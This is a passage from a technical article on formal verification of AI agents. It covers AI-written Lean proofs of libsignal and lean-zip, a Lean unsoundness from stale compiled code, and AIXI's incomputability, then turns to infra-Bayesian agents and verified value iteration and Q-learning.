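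The other was an overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To create an array, the runtime added the size of a small header to that of the data, and the sum could exceed the largest 64-bit number. With a 24-byte header, a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes of data comes to 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23. The runtime would then reserve only 23 bytes for the array, and later writes could run past the end.

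Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem, because in Lean's logic an array is a mathematical object, and creating one cannot fail or overwrite anything else. Csmith's tests of CompCert also found bugs only outside the verified part. But the overflow in Lean's runtime could affect many other Lean programs, however thoroughly verified.

| Project | Object of the proof | Trusted besides Lean's kernel |
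|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Code | AArch64 binary that uses libsignal | Specifications, machine model, contracts for cryptographic routines, hardware |
| SymCrypt | Rust source code | Specifications, Charon, Aeneas, Rust compiler, hardware |
| lean-zip | Lean functions | Statement of the theorem, Lean's compiler and runtime, C compiler, hardware |

### When compiled code disagrees with the logic

Lean's kernel can work out what a function returns by unfolding its definition and calculating step by step, but this is slow. Lean can also compile the function and run it. The command `native_decide` runs the compiled code and adds the result to the proof without a kernel check. If that result differs from what the definition implies, a false statement can enter the proof.

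A mismatch of this kind between Lean's logic and its compiled code came to light in September 2026. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) shows how one can arise. The paper gives a computer-assisted proof about the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two small matrices of bits, and it uses compiled checkers for speed. In a toy version, changing a definition but leaving its old compiled library in place made Lean accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows.

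Suppose someone changes the definition of a function f so that it returns false instead of true, but the old compiled code stays on the disk. `native_decide` runs the old code and records that f returns true. The kernel unfolds the new definition and computes that f returns false. Together, the two results give a contradiction.

Here the kernel accepted only inferences that the rules of Lean's logic allow, but one premise, which came from outside the logic, is false. Lean records the dependence on compiled code as an axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms can see it. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, rejects proofs that use `native_decide`.

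The matrix project used it anyway because the calculation took about 478,000 hours of processor time even with compiled code. To avoid stale libraries, the project stored each one in a directory named after a hash of its contents, so that changed contents get a new name. The project also repeated 382 batches with Lean's interpreter, which is 45 to 200 times slower, and describes a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check.

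The kernel can have bugs too. Lean's developers (2026) host independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, on a public site. If one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one has a bug. But a second kernel would not detect a false axiom if both were set to accept it.

### What cheap proofs change

Google DeepMind says the Signal work took four weeks. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks, while the original took about six person-years. The comparison favors the agents, because they had a finished proof to follow. The Signal team also had help from earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. These proofs clearly take less time than they used to, but Google DeepMind has not published the computing cost of its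 four weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how far their price has fallen.

The Signal team spent most of its effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The team found that writing specifications against real code also tested the published descriptions of a protocol, which often leave out details needed to implement it.

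Having agents write proofs can make specifications easier to review. A standard may define an operation with a short, slow calculation, while the code uses a much longer, faster one. An engineer short of time might write a specification that resembles the code, because that makes the proof easier. If agents do the proof, the specification can follow the standard almost line by line. The SymCrypt team writes specifications this way and accepts extra proof work to make its theorems clearer. Agents can also prove small consequences of a specification, or show that a known bad program violates it, as in the Signal test. Such a test would reveal the mistake in the formula from the action example, which every action satisfies.

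This makes the lower links of an AI agent's proof chain more practical to prove. If someone can define the planning algorithm precisely, other agents can probably do much of the proof that its code, and perhaps its binary, follows that definition. If nobody has formalised the goal of a task, an AI system could write the definition of q, but people would have to judge whether it describes what they want.

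### The worry about false confidence

Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, told Wired that he does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to candidates setting their own exams. He wants humans to review the specifications. That review depends on people staying attentive through thousands of lines, and they can easily approve lines they don't understand.

Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, welcomed the result, but one of his readers, Clive Robinson, asked who would ever read six million lines of Lean. People need to read only the 26,000 lines that define what the theorem means, because the kernel has checked the rest.

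Robinson's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that one strong part of a weak system can do harm because people then trust the whole system, and that an attacker who controls the phone can read messages before the app encrypts them. Some press coverage supports him. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) claims in its headline that the project proved WhatsApp's encryption works, but the theorem covers a test program that uses libsignal. Tom's Hardware calls the result a complete formal proof of the code that encrypts Signal chats, but also warns that the proof would probably not detect code added to the app to copy messages.

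A formal theorem at least lets readers check what it leaves out. A reader can see that the libsignal proof omits key generation, which would be much harder to learn from a general assurance that experts had reviewed the code. Chaudhuri himself says, in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software. Testing the whole compiled program can catch bugs in the parts that a proof leaves out. In lean-zip, the fuzzer found the overflow in the runtime without anyone having to specify what the runtime should do.

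## AIXI: an ideal agent that no program can compute

The first link of an agent's proof chain connects an ideal agent, which exists only as mathematics, to an algorithm that a computer can run. AIXI is the best-known ideal agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) suggests it as a mathematical definition of AI.

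To ask whether a program refines AIXI, we have to read AIXI as a specification. This specification requires the program to take, in every situation, an action that AIXI could take.

### The definition

At each step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and then receives an observation o_t and a reward r_t. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice as follows, except that W is an abbreviation added here:

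```
a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} ... max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + ... + r_{t+m}] · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which
    U(q, a_1 ... a_{t+m}) = o_1 r_1 ... o_{t+m} r_{t+m}
```

U is a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a possible environment that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and m is the number of steps AIXI looks ahead.

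The formula is easiest to read from the end. W is the total weight of all programs that would produce everything AIXI has seen so far, followed by one particular future. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. The sums average over what the environment may send, and the maxima pick the best action at each step, given what AIXI will have seen by then.

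Suppose AIXI maximizes only the next reward, and just two programs fit its history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for action B and 0 for action A, and a 12-bit program does the reverse. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, and AIXI chooses B. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any history that AIXI can encounter.

### Why no program can compute it

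To calculate W exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs ever produce the required output. Some run forever without producing it, and no general method can identify them all. The computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight once it produces the output. The total rises towards W, but the computer can't determine how far below W it still is.

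That rules out only the obvious method, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every other method fails too. Suppose some program p always took an action that AIXI could take. We could then write an environment that runs p alongside the agent. It gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what p would do, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first does something else.

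This environment is computable because p is, so it has a positive weight in AIXI's mixture of environments, say 2^−100. Suppose p acts in it. The rewards are all 0, and AIXI's predictions for the actions actually taken become accurate, so the value it assigns to following p falls towards 0. The value it assigns to departing from p stays at or above 2^−100, because the environment's predictions have all been correct and so it never loses weight. Eventually departing has the higher value. Since p cannot depart from itself, it then takes an action that AIXI would not take.

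The proof works for every universal machine, and whichever action AIXI takes when several are equally good. It gives the basic obstacle to refinement:

1. A program refines a specification only if the specification allows everything the program does.
2. Everything a program does is computable.
3. AIXI's specification allows at least one action in every situation, but no computable rule picks an allowed action in all of them.
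4. So no program refines AIXI.

AIXI always has a right action, so it is not a miracle in Morgan's sense, where the required result does not exist. However, no program can find that action every time. The only remedy is to weaken the specification until it allows some computable behaviour.

The argument does not apply to an agent with a fixed lifetime, such as 1,000 steps. That agent can encounter only finitely many histories, so a program could contain a finite table of the correct actions. But no program can take any lifetime as input and produce the correct table for it.

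### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter use levels to measure how far an agent is from being computable. Level 1 contains what a program can compute. Level 2 contains what a program can compute in the limit, which means that it produces an endless series of guesses that converge to the right answer but never signals that they have converged. Above level 2, even computing in the limit requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a program halts. The table gives the upper bounds that Leike and Hutter prove.

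| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that already knows its computable environment | 2 | 1 |

The two columns differ because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates can keep changing which one appears better, and no finite calculation can show that they are equal. An agent that may take any action within ε of the best does not need to determine whether they are equal.

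The original definition is one level further from computable than the revised one because it counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further rewards. An agent using the original formula chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised formula counts all rewards, so an agent using it chooses the first.

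Allowing the agent to fall short of the optimum by ε lowers AIXI's level of incomputability but doesn't always make it computable. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a large weight to an environment full of numbered puzzles. In puzzle n, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 if computation n ever halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum would have to choose correctly every time. It would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Leike and Hutter prove this only for some universal machines.

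### The choice of universal machine

AIXI's formula does not specify which universal Turing machine U to use. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because a different machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for AIXI, the choice can drastically change the agent's behavior.

For any computable policy, such as always staying still, Leike and Hutter build a machine that gives a high weight to an environment in which the agent gets reward 0 forever once it deviates from that policy. Until then, this environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture. In one version it has 10/11 of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 1/11. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the expected return from moving is at most 1/11 (about 0.09). If the expected return from staying still is more than 0.1, AIXI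 stays still. It never learns that moving would go unpunished, because it could find this out only by moving.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration alleviates such problems.

Thompson sampling is one way for an agent to explore. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats this as an addition to AIXI, so a program that explores this way follows a different specification from AIXI's.

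The choice of universal machine U can also make refinement trivial. For any computable policy and any ε, Leike and Hutter find a machine for which AIXI's expected return from the start is within ε of that policy's in every environment. For a fixed finite lifetime, they find a machine that makes all actions equally good, so every program refines AIXI. They call this second machine unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, but nobody has found an agreed test for whether a machine is natural. A claim that a program approximates AIXI therefore means little without a specified U, and U then belongs to the trusted base.

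### Four ways to relate a program to an ideal agent

Exact inclusion is ordinary refinement, in which the program takes only actions that the ideal agent could take. A proof of it would show that the program obeys every rule that the ideal agent obeys in every run. The program would also inherit the ideal agent's faults, such as staying still because of an empty threat, and the proof would not cover how long the program takes to decide. No program can refine AIXI this way, but programs can refine simpler ideal agents. If an agent considers finitely many environments with rational probabilities and looks a fixed number of steps ahead, a program can calculate its choices exactly.

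A weaker requirement is that the program's value be within ε of the ideal. This extends the tolerance in the earlier action-choice example from single actions to whole policies. A proof would show that the program's expected return is at most ε below the best possible, but not how the shortfall is spread over individual runs.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a robot can deliver a parcel by two routes. The safe route always gives a return of 1. The risky route gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99, but otherwise the robot destroys the parcel and the return is 0. A program that always takes the risky route has a value of 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the ideal, yet we should expect it to destroy 100 parcels over 10,000 deliveries. A program with a return of 0.99 on every delivery would satisfy the same bound without destroying any parcels.

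Requiring the bound to hold in every possible history does not help, because even the ideal agent would earn 0 after the parcel is gone. For this bound alone to keep total losses to one in a million, ε would have to be at most one millionth.

AIXI's expected return is also an average over its whole mixture of environments. If the real environment has less than 1% of the weight, a program could fail completely in it and still be within 0.01 of AIXI's expected return.

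Convergence in the limit can mean that the program's choice in a given situation improves as it calculates for longer. Leike and Hutter prove that this is possible for the revised version of AIXI with slack ε, which they shrink towards 0 as the agent gets older. Convergence can also mean that the agent's performance approaches the optimum as it gains experience. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a limit-computable agent that achieves this on average over time, which AIXI does not do in general.

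Neither kind of proof establishes how long convergence takes. A program that takes terrible actions for its first billion steps can still converge, so no finite test could show that it violates the specification. A real robot also has to act before its guesses have converged.

An agent can count as converging to optimal behavior with experience even after a disastrous mistake. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and the good action in one is the bad action in the other. No agent can do well in both. After the wrong choice, an agent can never earn more than 0, so a definition that compares it with the best possible future from its current position counts it as optimal.

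In the remaining relation, the program refines a weaker specification, which is some property that we have proved AIXI has. Ordinary refinement tools work here if the property concerns single runs. The proof would cover only that property of AIXI, so its value depends on how much the property rules out. For example, AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so a program that ignores its rewards also meets this specification.

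### AIXItl: a computable version with an impossible running time

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, has limits on the length l of the programs it considers and on the time t that each may use per step. These programs are candidate policies, and each outputs an action together with an estimate of the future reward it would earn. AIXItl works like this:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every string up to a chosen proof length and keeps those that prove that some program never overestimates its reward, as measured by AIXI's mixture.
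2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs for time t, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. A program that does not answer in time gets an estimate of 0.

Each step takes time of order 2^l · t. For l = 100, which is less than 13 bytes of code, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. Running them one after another at a microsecond each would take about 40 million billion years for a single decision. The initial proof search takes time of order p² · 2^p, where p is the maximum proof length in bits. Hutter expects this search to take even longer than a step, because proofs are usually much longer than the programs they describe.

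AIXItl is computable, so it does not refine AIXI exactly. Hutter's theorem also does not show that AIXItl's value is within ε of AIXI's. The theorem guarantees a weaker property, of the fourth kind: AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose proof is short enough. This guarantee does not cover good programs that cannot justify high estimates or that need longer proofs.

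A high estimate does not guarantee a high return, because AIXItl may switch programs. Suppose one program correctly estimates 0.5 now but estimates 0 at the next step, although its plan is still worth 0.5. Programs are allowed to underestimate in this way. If another program then estimates 0.1, AIXItl switches to it and may earn only 0.1. Hutter mentions the related difficulty that one program may be unable to continue a strategy that another began.

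Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI "in some sense" as all the limits grow, but does not prove it. Since AIXItl is an algorithm, a program could refine it exactly. The proof chain would then be sound from AIXItl down, but in practice the program would never finish its first decision.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a program that runs

Veness and colleagues built an agent that runs on ordinary computers and reported encouraging results in several small test environments. They made two replacements.

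The first is the planner. AIXI's alternating sums and maxima cover every possible future. With 4 actions, 16 possible combinations of observation and reward, and 10 steps of lookahead, there are 64^10 futures, or over a billion billion. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples futures at random, and samples the promising actions more often. Given enough time, its estimates converge to the true values for the model it uses.

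The other replacement is the class of environments. In place of all programs, the agent uses prediction trees, which predict the next bit from at most the last D bits of history. There are only 5 such trees for D = 2 but 458,330 for D = 5. Context tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the rule for each point in the tree:

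P = ½ · (prediction from the counts at this point) + ½ · P_0 · P_1.

Here P is the probability of the bits that followed this context. The first term covers trees that stop at this context, and the second covers trees that also branch on whether the bit before it was 0 or 1. As in AIXI, simpler models get more weight.

Veness and colleagues prove that the expected total of the squared prediction errors is at most

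−ln w + D(μ‖ρ)

for every model ρ in the class. In this formula w is the model's initial weight, and D(μ‖ρ) measures how far its predictions are from the real environment μ. If μ is itself one of the trees and has weight 2^−20, the total stays below 14 however long the agent lives. If the rewards depend on a bit that the trees cannot reach, D(μ‖ρ) may grow without limit, and the bound is then of no use.

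With a fixed depth, more computing time does not bring this agent closer to AIXI. Its planner converges to the best action for the mixture of trees, but AIXI may choose another action because its mixture contains programs that no tree can represent. The planner's convergence therefore does not guarantee a value within ε of AIXI's. The prediction bound does not guarantee this either. AIXI has a similar bound for all computable environments, but accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions.

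A proof chain would do better to start from the ideal agent that plans exactly with the mixture of trees. This agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and uses computable probabilities, so a program can calculate its values. A proof could then bound the error that sampling adds. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as an optimality notion, not an algorithm. In such a chain, AIXI would explain the design but would not appear in the theorem.

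### Infra-Bayesian agents and the worst case

AIXI's guarantees assume that the real environment is in its mixture. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that this assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as powerful as the learner. For example, AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI may fall outside the mixture. For a computable agent with a small class of models, the real environment falls outside the class much more often.

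Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents use hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. In the simplest case a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, which Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calls a credal set. The environment may use any distribution in the set and may change it from one round to the next. The agent values an action x by its worst case:

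v(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected reward under P.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Then v(A) = 0.4 and v(B) = 0.5, so the agent takes B, although A might yield more.

This minimum resembles demonic choice, and the two coincide in a simple case. When the reward is 1 if a postcondition holds and 0 otherwise, and the set contains every distribution over the allowed outcomes, the worst expected reward is 1 exactly when every allowed outcome satisfies the postcondition. This is the rule for demonic choice. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) makes a similar connection for programs whose open choices are probabilities. In its example, a robot's move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the chance of two successful moves lies between 0.36 and 0.81.

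In both settings, removing possibilities never lowers the guaranteed value of a fixed action. But Kosoy and Pathak judge a learner by regret, which is how far its earnings fall short of the highest value any action guarantees, and removing possibilities can increase regret. If we narrow A's range to between 0.7 and 0.9, the highest guaranteed value rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A learner that always takes B then goes from no regret to 0.2 per round.

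The comparison also covers only part of the theory. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can pair each probabilistic part with an offset, a term added to the expected reward. The simple match with demonic choice holds when all offsets are zero.

In her learning-theoretic programme, Kosoy treats alignment largely as a learning problem, so she looks for agents with proven limits on both regret and computing time. In a 2024 paper, she proved that regret over T rounds need only grow like √T for a large class of these problems, but she gave no limit on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. In that case, the rewards and constraints are linear, and the possible actions and outcomes each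 form a ball.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For example, if the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which planning is easy but learning is hard.

They require regret to grow no faster than T^(1−α) for some fixed α > 0. If regret only had to grow more slowly than T, a learner that needs exponential time could postpone its calculations until so many rounds had passed that its total running time was polynomial in the number of rounds. Requiring only convergence in the limit would allow the same delay, since it sets no deadline.

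A specification with a regret bound of this kind allows a program to fall short of optimal by a limited amount, which AIXI's does not, and in the linear case we know that an efficient program can meet it. But it still bounds only an average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it allows a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds. If the best action guarantees a reward of 1 in every round, the learner may earn nothing in 100 of them.

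## Value iteration and Q-learning: machine-checked theorems and runnable planners

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a world by its states, the actions available in each state, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards and probabilities are known, a program can compute nearly optimal actions. A program can therefore provide the first link of the proof chain for such an MDP, which no program can do for AIXI.

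Work on MDPs in proof assistants has produced two kinds of theorem. Some are about an algorithm, for example that its estimates converge to the true values. These theorems concern infinite sequences of real numbers and don't require a written program. Others are about a runnable program, which has to store data, do arithmetic and terminate.

### The Bellman operator

The value of a state is the expected total of all future rewards under the best policy, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Let V be any guess at these values. The Bellman operator B turns it into a new guess:

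```
(BV)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, a) · V(s') ]
```

The sum runs over the possible next states s'. The new guess is the value of taking the best action for one step, using the old guess for everything after it. B leaves only the true values V* unchanged. Value iteration starts from any guess and applies B repeatedly. Each application to all the states is called a sweep.

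This works because B is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose V and W differ by at most d in every state. For any action, the expected value of the next state is an average of the guesses, so the two averages also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. The rewards are the same in both cases, so each action's score differs by at most γd, and so does the highest score. Taking W = V* shows that every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

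If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, all values lie between 0 and 10, so a first guess of 0 everywhere is off by at most 10. After n sweeps the error is at most 10 × 0.9^n, which is 0.0106 for n = 65 and 0.0096 for n = 66. So 66 sweeps bring the error below 0.01, however many states there are. A world with one state and a reward of 1 at every step needs all 66. Its true value is 10, and the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on.

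A program can bound its error without V* by measuring the largest change the last sweep made to any estimate. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times that change, or 9 times for γ = 0.9. A programmer who overlooks this factor might stop once a sweep changes no estimate by more than 0.01. In the one-state world that happens after 45 sweeps, when the error is still 0.087.

### CertRL's proofs in Coq

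In *CertRL* (2020), Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues proved in Coq (now called Rocq) that value iteration and policy iteration converge. They believe this is the first formal proof of these results. They wrote it because work on formally constrained reinforcement learning proves that an agent obeys a safety rule but leaves the learning algorithm itself in the trusted base.

Textbook convergence proofs are full of small error terms. CertRL avoids most of them with a rule called metric coinduction. If some starting point has a property and a contraction preserves it, then the contraction's fixed point has it too, provided that the limit of any convergent sequence has the property whenever all the terms do. The rule works for "at most 10" but not for "less than 10", because the estimates in the one-state world (1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on) are all below 10 but converge to 10.

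The rule gives a short proof that the fixed point of B is the best value any policy can achieve. For a policy σ, let B_σ be the operator that takes σ's action instead of the best one. Its fixed point is σ's own value, V_σ. The best action scores at least as high as σ's, so

V_σ = B_σ V_σ ≤ B V_σ.

B preserves the property "at least V_σ", so by coinduction its fixed point V* is also at least V_σ. For the other direction, the greedy policy takes the best action according to V*. When σ is this policy, B_σ leaves V* unchanged, so the policy's value is V*. The second half of the proof takes 15 lines of Coq, about as long as the proof in English.

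CertRL also avoids matrices of transition probabilities by representing a step as a function from a state to a list of possible next states with their probabilities. It chains these functions into many steps using a general construction called the Giry monad.

Policy iteration computes the value of the current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that value, and repeats until the value stops changing. Each new policy is at least as good as the last, and a finite MDP has only finitely many policies of the kind CertRL considers, so the process ends.

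Those policies always take the same action in the same state. CertRL's main theorems leave open whether a policy that has a memory, or one that chooses at random, could do better. Later work in Isabelle ruled this out. CertRL also proves that after n sweeps from 0, the estimate is exactly the best achievable reward over n steps. In the one-state world, the third estimate is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which is the reward over three steps.

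As an example, Vajjha and colleagues defined a world in which a turtle on a 5 × 5 grid collects stars and avoids red squares, but moves in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. They proved that this world is an MDP, so all their theorems apply to it. They did not build a verified planner that could find the turtle's route.

### Q-learning and one long run of experience

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them and learns from what happens. It keeps a table q with an entry for each pair of a state and an action. When the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S', it changes one entry:

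```
q(S, A) := q(S, A) + α · (R + γ · max_b q(S', b) − q(S, A))
```

Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and the step size α is 0.1. The observed target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.14.

Linear temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of one fixed policy. It describes each state by a list of features x(s) and estimates the state's value as the weighted sum x(s)·w. Its update changes the weights:

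```
w := w + α · (R + γ · x(S')·w − x(S)·w) · x(S)
```

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that both methods converge almost surely (with probability 1) when the samples are Markovian, meaning that they come from one continuous run and each depends on the one before. Published proofs in this field have been wrong before. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper with a major result that was entirely wrong, according to its erratum.

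The proof rests on a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Let Z_n be a random quantity that is never negative, such as a measure of the table's error after n steps. Suppose its expected next value is at most its present value, plus a small percentage and a small amount, minus some decrease. If the percentages and the amounts both have finite totals, then Z_n converges almost surely, and the total decrease is finite. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* states the condition in symbols, where F_n stands for everything that has happened up to step n:

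```
E[Z_{n+1} | F_n] ≤ (1 + β_n) · Z_n + ξ_n − ζ_n
```

All the terms are nonnegative, and the sums of β_n and ξ_n are finite. Zhang formalized a special case:

```
E[Z_{n+1} | F_n] ≤ (1 − T_n) · Z_n + C · T_n²
```

Here the T_n are positive and their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite. The decrease at step n is T_n · Z_n, so these products have a finite sum. If Z_n converged to 0.2, it would eventually stay above 0.1, and the total decrease would be infinite because it would be at least 0.1 times the sum of the remaining T_n. The same reasoning rules out any positive limit, so the limit must be 0. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the same kind of argument in a proof about another learning method.

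Applying this to Q-learning requires Z_n to be a smooth measure of error, but the contraction argument concerns the largest error in the table, which is not a smooth function of the entries. Zhang therefore uses the p-norm, (Σ |x_i|^p)^(1/p), which is close to the largest error when p is large. For 100 state-action pairs that the agent visits equally often, and a discount of 0.9, p has to exceed about 4,600, which is acceptable because a proof about limits can use any p, however large.

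Markovian samples cause a further difficulty because the next sample is biased towards states near the agent's current one. The proof groups the steps into increasingly long blocks, so that over a block the agent visits each state-action pair about as often as it does in the long run. The remaining bias is then small enough for the theorem to apply.

### What the Q-learning theorem assumes and omits

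The step size at time t must be 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. The usual conditions allow any ν above 1/2 and up to 1. They require the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the learner can correct an initial error of any size, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. A constant step size such as 0.1 fails the second condition. The narrower range comes from the block argument, and for independent samples Zhang needs only the usual conditions.

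The theorem also assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy under which it can get from any state-action pair to any other and is not locked into a cycle. Q-learning still learns the values of the best policy even if the agent follows a poor one. But an agent that explores less as it learns doesn't have a fixed policy, and Zhang expects such cases to need major changes to the framework. The assumption also excludes permanent accidents, such as a robot breaking beyond repair, because the agent can't get back from the broken state to the others.

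Mark Chevallier suggested in his 2024 thesis that a formal proof for Q-learning was close, because he had formalized an older convergence theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. Zhang disagrees, and a small example supports him. Suppose the agent visits some state-action pair only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The visits never stop, but with ν = 0.7 the step sizes at those times add up to less than 3, which may not be enough to correct the entry. A convergence proof therefore has to include a proof that this almost never happens. The difficulty disappears if each pair has its own counter for the step size, but practitioners rarely use one.

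For linear TD, the limit is a particular set of weights that may not give the true values, because a weighted sum of the features can't always represent them. The theorem does not extend to neural networks or bound how long convergence takes.

The theorem also does not describe any running program. In Lean, the tables and weights hold real numbers, and the linear TD update is marked `noncomputable`. An ordinary implementation would eventually stop learning. In 32-bit floating point, numbers near 5 are about 4.8 × 10^−7 apart, and adding less than half that gap leaves the stored number unchanged. With ν = 0.7, the step size after about 108 million steps is too small for a difference of 0.1 between the target and a stored 5 to change the entry. More precision postpones this, but the theorem requires that updates never be lost to rounding.

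Zhang began with no knowledge of Lean and finished the project in three months of part-time work, with help from Gemini and ChatGPT. About a tenth of the code proves one equation about conditional expectations that a person would accept at a glance. In November 2025, he thought language models could not have done it alone, mainly because they could not reliably turn informal theorems into formal ones.

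That judgment soon became outdated. The agents that proved libsignal's security also helped write its specifications. Closer to learning theory, *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes an automated system whose 7,384 lines of Lean prove convergence rates for an optimization method. The file that states the theorems imports the proof development, which makes the statements harder to review separately. A later project by the same system separates the two. For the generalization theorems in *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), people designed the proofs and agents filled in the details.

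### Planners extracted from Isabelle

A verified planner needs a proof that covers its data structures. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) start in Isabelle with the probability space of all infinite runs and define a policy's value as its expected discounted reward. They prove that some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal among all policies, including those with memory and random choices. They also prove that several algorithms stop and return a policy within ε of the optimum.

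Their stopping rule includes the factor that the careless programmer forgot. The program stops when a sweep changes every value by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). The estimates are then within ε/2 of the true values, and the other ε/2 covers the loss from acting on estimates.

The refinement to code replaces mathematical objects in stages:

1. The reward and transition functions become finite maps, and the sets of actions become finite sets. The proofs use only the general properties of maps and sets.
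2. The maps become concrete structures. The final version stores an array with one entry per state, and each entry is a balanced search tree that leads from an action to its reward and transitions.
3. Isabelle's code generator extracts a program in the language Standard ML.

The proofs in the first stage don't mention trees or arrays, so the developers could change the data structures without proving the algorithms correct again. The code generator, the Standard ML compiler and the parser that reads the problem files remain in the trusted base.

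Formalization also exposed a gap in a standard textbook's proof for Gauss–Seidel value iteration, which uses each new value within the same sweep and so usually needs fewer sweeps than standard value iteration. The proof relies on the existence of a best choice of actions for this version, which the textbook didn't prove. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that one exists, and they had to change the algorithm's last step to prove that its policy is nearly optimal.

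The extracted program represents real numbers as exact fractions, which keeps the theorem valid, but the fractions grow. In the one-state world the estimates are 1, 19/10, 271/100 and so on, and after 66 sweeps the denominator has 66 digits. The developers also built a floating-point version, which is faster but loses the guarantee.

They tested both on 47 problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition, with four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. The discount was 0.95 and ε was 0.05. PRISM, an unverified tool for analysing probabilistic systems, used floating-point arithmetic. The table shows the total number of problems solved.

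| Algorithm | Exact fractions | Same algorithm in floating point | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 24 | 41 | 35 |
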